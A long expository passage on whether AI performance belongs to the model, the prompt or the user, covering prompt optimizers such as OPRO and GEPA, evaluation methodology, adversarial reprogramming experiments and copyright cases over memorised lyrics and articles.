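Here θ is the model's capacity, *s* the user's skill and *x* the effort put into prompting. A slightly better model makes extra effort more worthwhile while quality is below about 63 per cent, but less worthwhile above that point, because little room for improvement remains.

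The theory is worse at explaining why people wrote longer prompts. If each unit of effort reduces the user's net benefit by *k*, the best amount of effort is ln(θs ÷ k) ÷ (θs). With *s* = 1 and *k* = 0.01, doubling θ from 0.5 to 1 lowers the best amount from about 7.8 units to 4.6. So when *k* is small, as the researchers assume, users should put less effort into prompting the better model. If longer prompts reflect more effort, the participants put more effort into prompting it.

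Whether contributions add up also depends on the scale. Suppose a model succeeds half the time, so its odds are 1 to 1, and a better model and a better prompt each triple the odds. Either change raises the success rate to 75 per cent, and both together raise the odds to 9 to 1, or 90 per cent. In percentage points, the interaction is 90 − 75 − 75 + 50 = −10. On a log-odds scale, where tripling the odds is always the same step, the interaction is zero and the model and prompt get equal credit. CLIP similarity scores have no natural unit, so even a perfectly additive result would be additive only on the chosen scale.

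### What this means for the pair view

The 13 points of interaction are the best support for the pair view in this example. They appear only when the new model is used with the new prompts, so it seems natural to credit them to the combination.

A defender of the model view can reply that both models received the same detailed prompts and only the new one made good use of them. On this view, the ability to follow a detailed description belongs to the new model, and the prompts merely revealed it, as advice about heavy darts reveals Smith's skill. The arithmetic is compatible with both accounts.

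It also divides only a gain, not the ability itself. If we start from nothing instead of from the old model and its prompts, a prompt without a model scores zero, and so does a model without a prompt. All 75 points then come from the interaction between the two, and averaging the orders gives each 37.5. Any model and prompt would get equal shares this way, however good or bad either was, so we learn nothing about this pair from the split.

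Here too, "pair" could mean a model and a prompt, or a model and the prompt's writer. The replay measured a model with a prompt, since the prompts, like Jo's published instruction, worked without the people who had written them. But the writer had looked at the target image, tried a description, seen the result and revised the prompt. Recreating a different image requires a new prompt, and therefore somebody or something to write it.

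Random assignment varied only the system that people received, so the whole gain of 0.0164 is an effect of giving them DALL-E 3 instead of DALL-E 2. Part of that effect occurred because DALL-E 3 led them to write better prompts. Saying that "the users" caused half of the gain is therefore compatible with saying that the model caused all of it.

### A person's skill alone and with AI

Observing the same person with and without a model can show more about what the person contributes. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) used data on 667 people who had worked on reasoning tasks to estimate each person's ability to solve problems alone and their separate ability to solve them with AI.

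Their method builds on item response theory, which psychologists developed for educational tests. In its simplest form:

P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

On a question of difficulty 1, a person with an ability of 0 succeeds about 27 per cent of the time. If her ability with AI is 2, she succeeds about 73 per cent of the time with it. If difficulty were left out, a person who happened to get easy questions with the AI would seem unusually good at using it.

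Riedl and Weidmann found that GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points and Llama-3.1-8B by 23. The people who were best at solving problems alone also did best overall with AI, but weaker solvers gained more from it, so a model's contribution varies from person to person. Solving problems alone and solving them with AI were still distinct abilities, which means solo skill does not fully determine how well a person does with a model.

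People who were better at working out what others know and adapting to it, a skill psychologists call theory of mind, did better when working with AI but not when working alone. The same user also got better replies at moments when they were taking the AI's perspective well. Riedl told Northeastern University that "There's no special AI skill", only ordinary soft skills. That goes a little beyond the evidence, because people with strong theory of mind may also differ in other ways that help. But if he is broadly right, what a user and a model can do together can change within a single conversation while the model stays the same.

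"Synergy" in this work means an improvement over the person alone. The MIT Sloan School of Management describes a stricter usage, which calls that improvement "augmentation" and reserves "synergy" for when the pair beats both the person alone and the AI alone. In one of its examples, identifying birds in pictures, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. The pair view is more persuasive here than when a person merely does better with a chatbot than without one, since the chatbot alone might have done better still.

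### The same prompt or the best one for each model

Comparing models fairly is difficult if they respond differently to the same prompts. HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a benchmark from Stanford University, gave every model the same prompts. Its makers avoided what they called "model-specific incantations". They accepted that other prompts would produce better results and might change the ranking, but they regarded prompts as user behaviour. They also hoped that a prompt suited to one future model would suit the others.

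Harding and Sharadin object that this confuses a claim about a model with a claim about its users. They want evaluators to find the best prompt for each model, and they use the conditional analysis to exclude prompts that give away the answer. Identical conditions can handicap models differently, just as one test can suit one animal species better than another. A fair test would remove each model's handicap, even if this means testing the models under different conditions.

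Invented scores for two models show how much can depend on the choice:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 70 | 65 |
| Second prompt | 74 | 48 |
| Third prompt | 66 | 82 |
| Average of the three | 70 | 65 |
| Best of the three | 74 | 82 |

Model A wins by five points with the standard prompt and on average, but Model B wins by eight when each has its best prompt. The better choice for a buyer depends on how many of the staff will find the best prompt for whichever model they get. If a share *p* of them do and the rest use the standard prompt, Model A scores 70 + 4p on average and Model B scores 65 + 17p, so B is better if *p* is above 5 ÷ 13, or about 38 per cent.

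The image experiment is a real example, although it compared average prompts rather than the best ones. DALL-E 3 led DALL-E 2 by 0.0084 when both used the older prompts and by 0.0144 when both used the newer ones. When each used the prompts people had written for it, the lead was 0.0164. A test that kept the older prompts would have missed about half of the improvement users got.

HELM's argument that prompts are user behaviour supports collecting prompts from users rather than giving every model one template written by researchers. Chang and colleagues came closer to this by recording real conversations. A single template still requires few resources, is easy to repeat, and prevents a developer from spending far longer on prompts for its own model than on prompts for a competitor's. The best-prompt approach needs some protection against this, because the best *known* prompt depends partly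 on how long somebody has searched.

Each method also fits one view of ability better than the others. Finding the best prompt makes sense if a prompt only reveals what a model can do. On the relative view, the evaluator should use the prompts of the people named in the claim, which a standard template or the best prompt usually won't represent.

### How the evaluator's assumptions change a score

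Every benchmark score relies on some assumption about how ability produces answers. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should state that assumption. (This is not the Jo of the car wash experiment.) Most published scores, they point out, follow classical test theory, which treats each observed score as true ability plus random error. Averaging enough answers then cancels the error. This may be reasonable for human test-takers, whose slips are often random, but a model's score can shift systematically with the wording. They therefore propose adding further terms:

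score = ability + effect of wording + effect of settings + effect of context + random error

Averaging over many questions removes only the last term. When wording matters, the ability can be recovered on the assumption that the effect of wording averages to zero over all natural ways of phrasing a question.

That assumption again depends on the reference prompters, because someone has to decide which phrasings count as natural and how common each one is. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 80 per cent of the time when people word it carefully and 40 per cent when they word it casually. If both wordings are equally common, the model's ability on that question is 60 per cent, and careful wording adds 20 points. If nine people in ten word it carefully, the ability is 76 per cent, and careful wording adds only four points.

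The formula also adds the effects of wording and context together, which assumes that neither changes the effect of the other. The car wash experiments suggest that this assumption can be wrong, since the four-step instruction worked in a short prompt but largely failed inside InterviewMate's long one.

To find out how much wording matters, Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models on eight tasks, such as choosing a rhyme or recognising sarcasm. They compared each model's accuracy on the original questions with its average over 20 reworded versions. The two differed by up to 15 percentage points, and not always in the same direction. On the rhyming task, one Llama model scored below its average with the original wording, while a Qwen model and a Gemma model scored above theirs.

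The rewording also changed some rankings. With the original wording, a smaller Qwen model and a smaller Gemma model each beat a larger one from the same family on questions about cause and effect. The larger models did better when the researchers averaged over the new versions. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which they tested on two sets of questions, were generally less sensitive to rewording. Their scores on a film recommendation task differed by up to about eight points.

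Some of this variation came from changes other than harmless rephrasing. The researchers also shuffled any answer options. One of their printed examples asks whether "beer" or "wear" rhymes with "declare", but the reworded version offers "bear" or "wear", which both rhyme with it. By Harding and Sharadin's test, that is a relevant change to the question, so a different answer would not show that the model is sensitive to mere wording.

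Scores can also change when the answers and prompts stay the same. Jo and Wilson found that a Qwen model with equal accuracy on two tasks had a lower estimated ability on the one with easier questions, because item response theory gives more credit for success on hard questions. In another comparison, two methods estimated the models' social reasoning from the same answers. Under the first, poor film recommendations could be attributed only to weak social reasoning. Under the second, they could also be attributed to a lack of general knowledge, and the models' social reasoning scores were much higher.

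Jo and Wilson do not think any of these theories is right for every purpose. They propose an "Evaluation Card" on which evaluators record what a higher score means, what skills the tasks require and whether the conclusions hold under other plausible theories. Evaluators also record which sources of variation they averaged over and which they held fixed. An evaluator who follows Harding and Sharadin selects the best prompt for each model, so they neither average over prompts nor hold one fixed. They would also need to record how many prompts they tried on each model and who wrote them.

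## Prompts written by an optimizing program

An evaluator who wants the best prompt for each model can leave the search to a program. A prompt optimizer starts with a simple prompt and a set of labelled examples, which are questions with known right answers. It then works in a loop:

1. Propose new prompts.
2. Run the model with each of them on labelled examples and score the replies.
3. Keep the better prompts and revise them in the light of the scores.
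4. Repeat until the budget runs out, then report the best prompt.

The parameters of the model that answers the questions never change. A language model usually writes the proposals as well.

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes OPRO, an early optimizer of this kind built at Google DeepMind. At each step, OPRO gives a language model the 20 best instructions so far, their scores and three sample questions, and asks for eight new instructions. A second model then tries each new instruction on about 260 school mathematics problems. With no instruction, the second model, PaLM 2-L, solved 34.0 per cent of the test problems. With "Let's think step by step", a phrase human researchers had found, it solved 71.8 per cent. At its 107th step, OPRO found "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which raised the figure to 80.2 per cent.

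A person could hardly have predicted how these prompts would score. "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5 per cent, but "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", which combines it with the human researchers' phrase, scored 49.4 per cent.

### How GEPA revises a prompt

OPRO's proposals rely mainly on scores. The optimizer that Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe also uses a written record of what went wrong. One of its tasks is HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The system under test searches for articles, summarises them, writes a second search query and then answers, with a separate prompt for each stage. GEPA improves these prompts as follows:

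1. Pick a candidate set of prompts and run the system on three training questions.
2. Record what the model wrote, its score and the checker's comments. For HotpotQA, the comments list the relevant articles that the system has still not found.
3. Show this record to a language model and ask it to rewrite one of the prompts.
4. Run the same three questions again, and discard the new version unless the average score has risen.
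5. Score each surviving version on a separate validation set, which for HotpotQA has 300 questions.
6. When the budget runs out, return the candidate with the best validation average.

GEPA chooses which prompt to revise at random from the candidates that lead on at least one validation question, favouring those that lead on many. Suppose one candidate gets the first eight of ten questions right and another gets only the last two right. A program that always revised the candidate with the best average would lose whatever made the second one work on those two questions. On four tasks with the small model Qwen3 8B, GEPA's rule produced an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the candidate with the best average.

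The original prompt for the second search query named only the inputs and the output. GEPA rewrote it to explain that the first search often finds only one of the things the question is about, and that the missing article tends to cover something broader. For example, if the first summary gives a small parish's population but the question is about the wider region, the new query should name the region.

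The table shows test scores before and after optimization, and the number of trials the search used with Qwen3 8B. A trial is one run of the system on one example, including scoring.

| Task | GPT-4.1 Mini | Qwen3 8B | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: questions that need several articles | 38.0 → 69.0 | 42.3 → 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer: finding the articles that bear on a claim | 46.3 → 51.7 | 35.3 → 52.3 | 7,051 |
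| IFBench: obeying exact constraints on an answer | 47.8 → 52.7 | 36.9 → 38.6 | 3,593 |
| PUPA: using an outside model without leaking private details | 78.6 → 94.5 | 80.8 → 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025: competition mathematics | 49.3 → 59.3 | 27.3 → 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math: mixed mathematics | 58.2 → 64.1 | 48.7 → 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 53.0 → 65.2 | 45.2 → 54.9 | 3,936 |

The whole search with GPT-4.1 Mini cost $86. Agrawal and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B by reinforcement learning, which changes the parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. This took 24,000 trials per task and raised the average score by 3.7 points, while GEPA raised it by 9.6, although reinforcement learning did better on AIME. Research on these methods has continued. *Reflective Context Learning* (2026), for example, studies the basic operations of optimizing the text around a model.

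### A checker in place of an expert

GEPA's search produced the instruction to name the wider region in the second query, without a person supplying it. Similarly, Lizzie could find the right one of her hundred buttons without an adviser if she could keep pressing until a light came on.

Yang and colleagues tested how much the scores help the search. They asked a model for 50 instructions at once, without giving it any scores, and none beat the starting instruction, "Let's solve the problem", which scored 60.8 per cent on the test. When the model was given the scores after each batch of eight, it found "Let's do the math!", which scored 76.3 per cent, within 48 new instructions.

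A program that writes prompts without a way to check the results cannot detect when it has made a prompt worse. *Automatic Prompt Generation via Adaptive Selection of Prompting Techniques* (Ikenoue, Tashiro and Kuroyanagi, 2025) describes a program that receives only a description of the task. It matches the description to a group of similar tasks and combines techniques that a language model has chosen for that group, such as assigning an expert role or asking for step-by-step reasoning. On an object-counting task, the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 10.8 to 70.0 per cent. But across all 23 tasks the average rose only from 23.9 to 28.0, and without the counting task the gain was about 1.5 points. On ten tasks the new prompts did worse than the originals. With a few labelled examples for each task, the program could have detected the larger losses and kept the original prompts for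 those tasks.

Building the checker also takes knowledge. For HotpotQA, somebody had to record which articles each question requires, and GEPA passed this information on in its comments. A search with a checker therefore requires knowing what counts as success instead of knowing what to write, which helps most where success is easier to recognise than to achieve.

Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to have GPT-4o write small programs for a specialised AMD chip. The checker compiled each program and measured how fully it used the chip's vector unit, which performs many calculations at once. Average use rose from 4.25 to 30.52 per cent. When a program failed, the checker also looked up the error in technical manuals and gave the relevant passages to the optimizer, so some of the expertise in the resulting prompts came from the manuals.

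In this experiment, GEPA searched on the same tasks it was meant to solve. That is reasonable if the goal is only to get fast programs, because the checker measures each program directly, but it is not enough to show how well the prompt would work on other programs.

### The best of a hundred useless prompts

Suppose that 100 prompts are all useless, so that with any of them the model answers yes-or-no questions correctly half the time by chance. An optimizer scores each prompt on the same 50 questions. A typical prompt gets about 25 right, and the chance that a particular prompt gets 34 or more is only 0.77 per cent. But the optimizer has 100 prompts to choose from:

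P(at least one prompt gets 34 or more) = 1 − (1 − 0.0077)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 54 per cent

On average, the best of the hundred prompts gets 33.8 of the 50 questions right, or about 68 per cent. An evaluator who saw only this prompt and its score would think it was much better than guessing. On new questions it would score about 50 per cent, because its lead came from luck with the first set.

The size of this effect depends on the number of questions, *n*. For 100 useless prompts, the best score is roughly:

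50 per cent + 2.5 × √(0.25 ÷ n)

With 500 questions instead of 50, the best useless prompt would score about 56 per cent. Trying more prompts makes the problem worse. On the BIG-Bench Hard reasoning tasks, OPRO scored instructions on at most 50 examples per task. Its default run of 200 steps, with eight proposals per step, produces up to 1,600 instructions. The best of 1,600 useless prompts would answer about 73 per cent of 50 yes-or-no questions correctly.

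OPRO's instructions were of some use, and many resembled one another, which makes luck a less likely explanation for their success. But Yang and colleagues found that accuracy was often 5 to 20 per cent higher on the examples used in the search than on the test. In two of their experiments they set aside a validation set, and accuracy on it rose and fell with accuracy in the search. The search was therefore still finding better prompts, although its scores overstated how good they were.

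The remedy is to test the prompt on held-out questions, which played no part in choosing it. The test must be large enough, because a useless prompt could still score from about 36 to 64 per cent on 50 new questions. The questions also stop being held out if someone tries many prompts on them and reports the best one. Yang and colleagues did something like this when they listed, for each pair of models, the instruction with the highest *test* accuracy. With 1,319 test problems, the best of 100 equally good instructions would gain only about three points by luck, so luck cannot explain a lead of 8.4 points over "Let's think step by step".

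GEPA's gains were also measured on held-out tests. The 31-point gain on 300 new HotpotQA questions is far too large to be luck. The ten-point gain on AIME is less certain because the test had only 30 problems, which the model attempted five times each.

### What the winning prompt contains

A held-out test can show that a gain is real, but the gain could have two sources. A prompt *reveals* an ability if it leads the model to use something already learned in training, and *installs* one if it supplies something essential that the model lacked. The model does better on new questions in both cases, so the test alone doesn't distinguish them.

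GEPA's prompts appear to both supply information and specify the form of the answer. Its standing instructions require the model that rewrites the prompts to include "all niche and domain specific factual information about the task", because the model that later uses the prompt may not have it. The prompt that GEPA wrote for the last stage of HotpotQA even contains three questions with their answers, one of which is that Al Ewing helped to create the comic *Zombo*. These answers are of little use on different questions. The same prompt also tells the model to give a nickname alone instead of a full sentence, and a plain "yes" or "no" where that is enough. The model thus learns from the prompt which answers the checker will accept. Some of the 31 points may therefore come from fixing the form of answers that were already right in substance. We would learn less about the model from that than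 from an improvement in its research.

*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) is a much clearer case of installing. A language model converts each token, a word or part of a word, into a list of numbers called a vector before processing it. The researchers chose a passage of text and adjusted a single input vector directly, without using words, until Llama-3.1-8B predicted that passage. They kept the model's parameters fixed throughout.

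One vector was enough for Llama to reproduce 1,568 tokens from a book with more than 99 per cent accuracy. The test supplied the correct earlier tokens at each step, so a mistake could not affect later predictions. Llama might have seen the books in training, but the researchers reached the same length with fan fiction published online after the model's release. With words drawn at random, one vector was still enough for 792 tokens.

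The model had no way of knowing the random words, so they must have come from the vector. Each new passage also needed a new vector. This is the "output 57" prompt on a larger scale, except that no human reader could spot the answer in it. The model did contribute something, since it had to unpack the vector, and models differ greatly at this. Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, managed only 80 tokens from a book. To separate the two contributions, Kuratov and colleagues subtracted the tokens that a model predicts correctly without the vector:

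token gain = tokens right with the vector − tokens right without it

For Llama-3.1-8B and books, the average gain was 1,094 tokens.

### Networks with nothing to reveal

If a prompt only reveals what training put into a model, the same search should fail on an untrained network. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, ran this comparison with image classifiers. They took six networks that others had trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, such as "white shark" and "ostrich". They placed a small picture of white squares in the middle of a larger image, then searched for a surrounding pattern that would make each network label the image "white shark" if there were three squares, "ostrich" if there were ten, and so on.

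With a suitable frame, every network counted the squares correctly at least 97 per cent of the time. Other frames made the networks read handwritten digits, with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy on new images. Each task used the same frame for every image, so the frame could not have contained the answers. When the researchers repeated the digit experiment on networks with random parameters, five of the six reached only 10 to 45 per cent (guessing gives about 10). Training on photographs had evidently given the trained networks something the frames could use, although nobody had trained them to read digits. The sixth random network, however, reached 93 per cent. *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022) cites later work in which the method usually, but not always, failed on untrained networks.

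Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, got better results from random networks by adjusting more than the input. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has an input layer that turns tokens into vectors and an output layer that turns vectors back into tokens. Zhong and Andreas trained only these two layers and left everything between them random. The networks then scored 100 per cent on four tasks, including adding ten-digit numbers and checking whether brackets balance. But they could store very few arbitrary facts. When trained to memorise random pairings between numbers, they got 4.5 per cent right, compared with 80.5 per cent for networks in which every layer was trained.

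Zhong and Andreas conclude that some abilities are present in transformers before any training. This is right in a sense, since the random middle layers did much of the computing. But the result depended on size. With vectors of 16 numbers instead of 1,024, the random networks got only 26.6 per cent of the additions right. A large random network offers so many possible computations that a search can find a useful one, much as a piano "contains" every sonata because some sequence of key presses will produce it.

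*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) goes further by proving that even a fully random transformer, with random input and output layers, can act as a general-purpose estimator when it has a suitable prompt. The estimator predicts a value by averaging known examples, giving more weight to those closest to the new case:

prediction = Σ (weight of example × its value) ÷ Σ (weight of example)

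With enough examples, this method can approximate a very wide range of functions. If success under some prompt were enough to have an ability, a random network would have nearly every ability. Harding and Sharadin's if-clause does not exclude this case, because the output changes correctly when the question changes. But the network has no information about the particular function, so all of that information has to come from the prompt.

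### Where revealing might end

One could try to separate the model's ability from what the prompt supplies by limiting the prompt's length, since a short prompt has room for few answers. Prompt length also gives a test of memorization. The limit has to count information instead of tokens, because Kuratov and colleagues' vector takes up the space of one token but holds a long passage.

Choosing one of 100 prompts that someone wrote without seeing the labelled answers can pass on at most 6.64 bits of information about those answers, less than the answers to seven yes-or-no questions can. If that choice greatly improves performance on hundreds of new questions, the search has supplied very little of the information needed, and the rest must come from the model or from what the prompts already said. This limit does not apply to GEPA, which writes new text after looking at the examples and can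 pass on as much information as the text can hold.

For training that changes a model's parameters, *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a related measure. The model predicts each label before learning from it, and the researcher adds up the bits needed to correct its predictions. The measure subtracts the bits that the finished model would need for the same labels:

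excess = bits needed while learning − bits needed by the finished model

Suppose a finished model needs 0.1 bits per label, or 100 bits for 1,000 labels. If it needed one bit for each of the first ten labels before reaching that level, it used 10 + 99 = 109 bits while learning, an excess of nine. If it took 900 labels to reach that level, it used 910 bits, an excess of 810. A large improvement with a small excess suggests that training brought out something already present in the model. There is no agreed limit on how large the excess can be before this stops being true.

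An evaluator can inspect a readable prompt more easily, but readability does not settle whose ability the success shows either. Anyone can find *Zombo* in GEPA's prompt and classify each line as format, method or answer, but no one can do this with Kuratov and colleagues' vector. The prompt "output 57" is readable even though it supplies the answer. An evaluator can also read "Take a deep breath" without learning why it works better than similar phrases.

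The amount of searching needed to find a prompt is better evidence of who could have found it than of what it does. Opening a safe may take thousands of attempts, but the contents were there before anyone found the combination. An ordinary user is unlikely to think of a prompt that took 7,000 trials to find, so the amount of searching matters a great deal on the relative view. On the model view, it matters only if the search also put information into the prompt.

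If a prompt works on new items, it did not install the ability merely by storing the answers. Elsayed and colleagues' frames work on new items, but Kuratov and colleagues' vectors do not. However, a prompt that teaches a method, like the lesson in column addition, also works on new items. It also matters how much the new items differ from the training examples. IFBench tests a model on 58 constraints that do not appear in the training examples, and there GEPA gained only 4.9 points with GPT-4.1 Mini and 1.7 with Qwen3 8B. We would expect such small gains if some of GEPA's larger gains elsewhere came from learning patterns specific to one task.

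A prompt's success on another model is harder to interpret. When Agrawal and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 Mini the prompts that GEPA had found for Qwen3 8B, unchanged, GPT-4.1 Mini's average score rose by nine points. The prompts may have contained information that any competent model could use, or both models may already have had the same ability and needed the same prompt to use it.

None of these limits marks a boundary by itself. The comparison with untrained networks comes closest to measuring what the model contributes, because it keeps the search the same and changes the network being helped, as with Smith and Susie at the dartboard. It shows the model's contribution as a matter of degree. If a network trained on photographs reads 97 per cent of digits correctly and its random counterpart reads 45 per cent, much of the trained network's success comes from its training, even if the frame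 was also essential.

### Behavioural science or another kind of training

Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, defend the search for good prompts as a form of behavioural science. They compare language models to a new kind of organism that scientists can study through its behaviour without first understanding its internal workings. Researchers discovered through prompting that models reason better when they write out their steps, and developers later built this into training. Prompting also exposes models' limits. In one of their examples, a model could decode simple shift ciphers, which replace each letter with one a fixed number of places along the alphabet, but did much worse for shifts rarely used on the internet.

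They reject the complaint that optimizing a prompt is cheating on a test. Like defenders of the pair view, they argue that nobody can test a model without a prompt. They describe the better results from a better prompt as a capability "of the system that 'runs' on the given prompt", just as engineers measure a program's speed on particular hardware. The pair here is the model and the prompt, so a successful search does not by itself justify a claim about the model alone.

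The opposing view is that prompt optimization is training by other means. Agrawal and colleagues' own mathematics supports it. They write the prompts as Π and the parameters as Θ, treat both as things a system can learn, and look for the combination with the highest expected score:

best (Π, Θ) = the pair that maximises the average score over the task

Reinforcement learning changes Θ and GEPA changes Π, but both use labelled examples and are scored on the same held-out test. A psychologist who rewarded a rat over thousands of trials would say the rat had *learned* to run the maze, not that it had known the way beforehand. By the same reasoning, a score after 7,000 trials would show what the system can learn.

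The comparison fails in one respect, because the model, unlike the rat, does not change. GPT-4.1 Mini has exactly the same narrow abilities after GEPA's search as before it. The results of the search are all in the text of the new prompt, so deleting that prompt removes the improvement.

Calling the process training also doesn't settle whether it gave the model a new ability. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that even methods that change the parameters can either make behaviours the model could already produce more likely or extend the range of what it can produce. The method's name doesn't show which has happened. Optimized prompts can do either too. "Let's do the math!" contains no mathematics, so PaLM 2-L must have supplied the method for each problem, whereas the prompts for the AMD chip included material from its manuals.

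An optimizer keeps whatever raises the score, but a behavioural scientist would also want to know why the score rises, and would change one thing at a time to find out. Agrawal and colleagues publish some of GEPA's intermediate prompts with their scores. A researcher could use these to remove GEPA's additions one by one and see which ones GPT-4.1 Mini can succeed without.

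## Song lyrics recited on request

When a model writes out a song, it may have stored the words in training, or the prompter may have supplied them. The Munich Regional Court I (Landgericht München I) had to decide between these explanations when GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, sued two companies of the OpenAI group over nine songs. The court explained its decision in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025).

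GEMA's lawyers submitted screenshots of a chat about each song. They asked, in German, questions such as "What are the words of [song title]?" and "What is the chorus of [song title]?", then requested the first and second verses. In other chats they asked for the guitar chords and then for the words. They used GPT-4 directly and also used agents based on GPT-4o, with web search switched off in the agents. An agent is a version of the chatbot that a customer can set up for a purpose. Nobody disputed that OpenAI had trained its models on the lyrics.

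OpenAI replied that the lawyers had provoked the outputs by trying their prompts repeatedly, giving the agents the role of an "expert in lyrics", and claiming in a note that the chatbot knew all lyrics and could reproduce them correctly and in full. To show how prompts can provoke lyrics, OpenAI submitted a riddle of 13 questions with one-word answers. One asked for six times six, and another for the surname of Manuel, Germany's goalkeeper when it won the 2014 World Cup. Read in order, the answers formed lines from the choruses of two of the songs, "Atemlos" and "36 Grad".

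The court thought the riddle supported GEMA. Each question in the riddle leads the model to a particular word, so a model that had not been trained on either song could have solved it. The riddle supplies the text piece by piece, much as the "output 57" prompt supplies a sum, whereas GEMA's questions supplied only a title.

Repeated attempts can make a useless prompt look good on a short test, but they can't explain a long recitation. The chorus of "36 Grad" has 25 words, and the chatbot gave all of them correctly. Suppose that a model without any memory of the song had a one-in-five chance of guessing each next word:

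0.2²⁵ ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁸

Even with a million attempts, the probability of a chance match would be about one in 300 billion. The court also ruled out chance because the lyrics were long and complex.

The chatbot gave the correct chorus of "36 Grad" and then invented a first verse. The invented verse didn't help OpenAI, because copyright also protects recognisable parts of a work. Claiming that the chatbot can recite the song would require a stricter standard of success and a count of the attempts.

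### Who made the copy

The court decided separately about the models and their outputs, and assumed different prompters for each. It held first that the models contain copies of the lyrics. It compared the parameters to an MP3 file, which also stores a work in a form that nobody can perceive without equipment. In its view, a copy can exist even if perceiving it takes special knowledge, such as full access to a model's parameters. The simple prompts served only to prove that the models contained the lyrics. For this claim, the reference prompters therefore include experts, and a working prompt counts even if few people could write it.

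OpenAI argued that the user alone makes the copy in an output, because the prompt largely determines the content and starts the process. Under German law, whoever controls the act of copying makes the copy. LG München I held that the companies controlled it, because they had chosen the training data, trained the models and designed their architecture. The court found that the prompts were simple and did not specify any content, and that merely triggering a copy does not make the user its maker. It contrasted this with an internet radio recorder, whose user does count as the person making the copy.

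But it left room for an exception, since an operator might lose control of the act to a user who provokes the output. The reference prompters for this second claim are therefore members of the public who ask a plain question, which excludes whoever wrote the riddle. The agents with their note about expertise are a harder case, because most people don't set up an agent to look up a song. But GEMA's lawyers had also used GPT-4 without an agent, which weakens the objection.

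The court ordered the companies to pay damages, in an amount still to be determined, and to stop or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The case then went on appeal to the Munich Higher Regional Court, where it was still pending on 31 July 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report by the music site laut.de on GEMA's win against the music generator Suno.

### The opening of a newspaper article

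The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 and attached 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing passages from its articles. OpenAI replied in a blog post, *OpenAI and journalism* (2024), that the newspaper seemed to have manipulated its prompts, often by including long excerpts from the articles. OpenAI's lawyers later told the court that the Times had needed tens of thousands of attempts and used deceptive prompts that broke the terms of use. The Times answered that it had given GPT-4 only the first few words or sentences of each article.

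OpenAI's reply combines two objections. The first is that the prompts contained the text. A prompt that quotes the opening of an article supplies that opening but not the paragraphs that follow, so if GPT-4 continued it word for word for long enough, those words came from the model. The second objection, that readers don't prompt like this, is more persuasive. If the 100 examples had taken 20,000 attempts, the success rate would be one in 200. That would be enough to prove that the model had stored the articles, but the method would be nearly useless to a reader who wanted to avoid paying for the newspaper.

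In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein allowed the main copyright claims to go ahead. At that stage a judge takes the facts in the complaint as true, so he did not have to decide whether the prompts were contrived or which prompters to use as the reference. OpenAI bases its argument on ordinary users who keep to the terms of use, while the newspaper's examples depend on somebody who already has the start of the article and is willing to keep trying.

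The parties can also look at what users type. In January 2026 Stein upheld an order that OpenAI hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. The publishers wanted them partly to answer the charge that they had manufactured their evidence. Such a sample can show how often ordinary prompts lead the model to reproduce an article, though it can miss rare prompts that would do so.

### Watermarks in generated pictures

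*Getty Images v Stability AI*, which the High Court in London decided in November 2025, concerned the image model Stable Diffusion. Some of the images it generated had distorted versions of the watermarks that Getty and its iStock service put on their photographs. Stability AI argued that Getty had contrived its examples, for example by using its own photo captions as prompts, and that users were responsible for what they generated.

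Mrs Justice Joanna Smith looked for evidence that real users in the UK had seen the watermarks, and considered the versions of the model separately. She found that Stability had infringed Getty's trade marks with some early versions, but called her findings "both historic and extremely limited in scope". She held the company responsible because it, unlike its users, controlled which images the model was trained on. The reference prompters here are actual UK users of a particular version, a narrower group than in Munich.

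During the trial, Getty dropped its copyright claim about outputs after Stability blocked the relevant prompts. Blocking a prompt changes only what people can get from the product. The model's parameters, and therefore its narrow abilities, stay the same.

Smith also held that the model was not an infringing copy, because it did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. The Munich court took a very different view of lyrics, but it also had different evidence, since GEMA had shown models reciting them at length. Getty received permission to appeal this point in December 2025.

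### Articles that the chatbot fetches

*Like Company v Google* is the EU Court of Justice's first case on generative AI. The Hungarian publisher Like Company alleges that Google's chatbot Gemini repeatedly reproduced its articles between June 2023 and May 2024. One of the prompts was a request for a summary of an article, published on one of Like Company's websites, about a singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. The Hungarian court asked, among other things, whether the chatbot's provider makes the copy when a user's instruction matches or refers to the text of an article.

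The Court had not ruled by 16 November 2026, when *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026) described the case as still pending. Its Advocate General has given non-binding advice in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026). He found nothing to support the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and concentrated on retrieval, in which the chatbot fetches web pages while answering.

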